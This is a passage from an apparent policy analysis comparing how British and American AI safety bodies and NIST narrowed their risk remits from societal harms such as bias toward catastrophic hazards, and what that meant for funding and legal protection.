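By November 2026 the institute had become more influential. It warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and proposed an international agreement with four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI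 is a force for good. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). None of the four aims mentions discrimination. Independent checks could cover it, but the institute, which is writing the standards, has been told not to focus on it.

### One list of twelve risks in the United States

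The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary guidance. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies' risk teams, NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and added a Generative AI Profile in July 2024.

The NIST profile lists twelve risks in alphabetical order. Information about CBRN weapons comes first and harmful bias sixth, with false statements, privacy and environmental damage in between. The entry on bias includes models that perform less well in certain dialects. For each risk, NIST suggests actions, such as testing a model before release, and a company can choose which to follow. The list is close to what a single duty would cover if it treated societal harms and catastrophic hazards equally, but the profile is voluntary.

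In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general AI risk management framework. The instruction did not mention CBRN, cyberattacks or bias as such. The revision was still in progress in August 2026, according to a notice on the online framework (NIST, 2023). In July 2026 NIST's published text still included a request that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in their workforce when managing AI risks. The framework's step on testing for bias and fairness also remained, according to *NIST AI RMF 1.1*, which adds that financial regulators still care about discriminatory results.

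The old text therefore lasted more than a year after the White House asked for changes. This delay does not protect the text, because any company reading the notice knows which parts the government wants to delete. But the wording of the instruction would allow NIST to remove every reference to diversity and still advise companies to check whether a model works equally well for different groups of users.

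### The American center loses its director and stops publishing

NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2026 its name changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to include President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Its recent work concerns security. DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the company Scale AI, helps agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them.

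The center is nevertheless struggling. It gets $10 million a year. A director hired in April 2026 was gone within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The center has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to suit the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the center more money.

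The public cannot easily check the government's other testing plans either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

The federal AI security center dropped the word "safety" from its name and concentrated on risks that both parties take seriously, but it still lost two directors within months. This suggests that a narrow remit may not keep catastrophe work out of politics. A bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding would give it firmer support. The House science committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

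### Whether catastrophe work gained money

Britain's institute has grown a great deal and now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute and £165 million for protection against biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Very little of this can have come from dropping research on bias. If that research would otherwise have taken a tenth of the institute's present budget, which is probably a high estimate, ending it would free £6.6 million a year. The Treasury did not give a period for the £120 million, but even over five years it comes to £24 million a year, almost four times as much. The institute had also planned to more than double its technical staff in 2024, before the change of name.

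The announcement came 20 months after the renaming and followed a summer in which AI models had broken into companies' systems, so ministers had a more immediate reason to spend than the new name. The name may also have helped by making the institute easier to defend in a budget that stressed national security.

The American case suggests that narrowing does not bring money by itself. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press, although most of the leading developers are American. Two countries are too few to show what determines such budgets, but they show that a government can take societal harms out of its guidance and still spend very little on catastrophic hazards.

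Some money for societal questions has gone elsewhere. The October package includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, one of the effects Birtwistle had said Britain still needed to understand. It includes no similar funding to study discrimination.

### Whether a shared remit protected societal harms

In Britain, work on bias shared an institute with work on weapons. This did not protect it from being cut, and may have made the cut easier. If the government had closed a separate institute for AI and discrimination, it would have had to dismiss a director and explain what happened to the staff. Instead, it removed bias from the institute's work with one sentence, and the institute carried on. Separate treatment is not necessarily safer, though, since Colorado's discrimination law stood alone and legislators replaced it before it took effect.

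The legal form of a commitment to address societal harms seems to matter more than whether one body handles both kinds of harm. A policy paper set out the British body's remit, so a minister could change it in a press release. NIST's framework is a published standard with many users, and revising it has taken more than a year. In the EU, the Code's drafters removed discrimination from the list of required risks in under three months, but they could not remove fundamental rights from the AI Act, which only Parliament and the member states can amend. Even a statute guarantees little in practice, as the US Forest Service's long preference for timber showed.

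### An assessment that covers both

The British institute's founding paper also made it the secretariat for an international review of the evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies. Its 2025 edition covered both societal harms and catastrophic hazards, and each side in the argument over the institute's new name cited the part that supported its position. Birtwistle cited the finding that AI can amplify social and political biases and cause discriminatory outcomes, while Kyle cited the warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

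Covering both societal harms and catastrophic hazards is much easier in a report than in a testing programme. A chapter on bias doesn't take laboratory time away from work on pathogens, and it doesn't require companies to do anything. Even so, the 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier of AI. It still covered manipulation and the effects on jobs and human autonomy, alongside weapons and loss of control, but it no longer had a separate section on bias.
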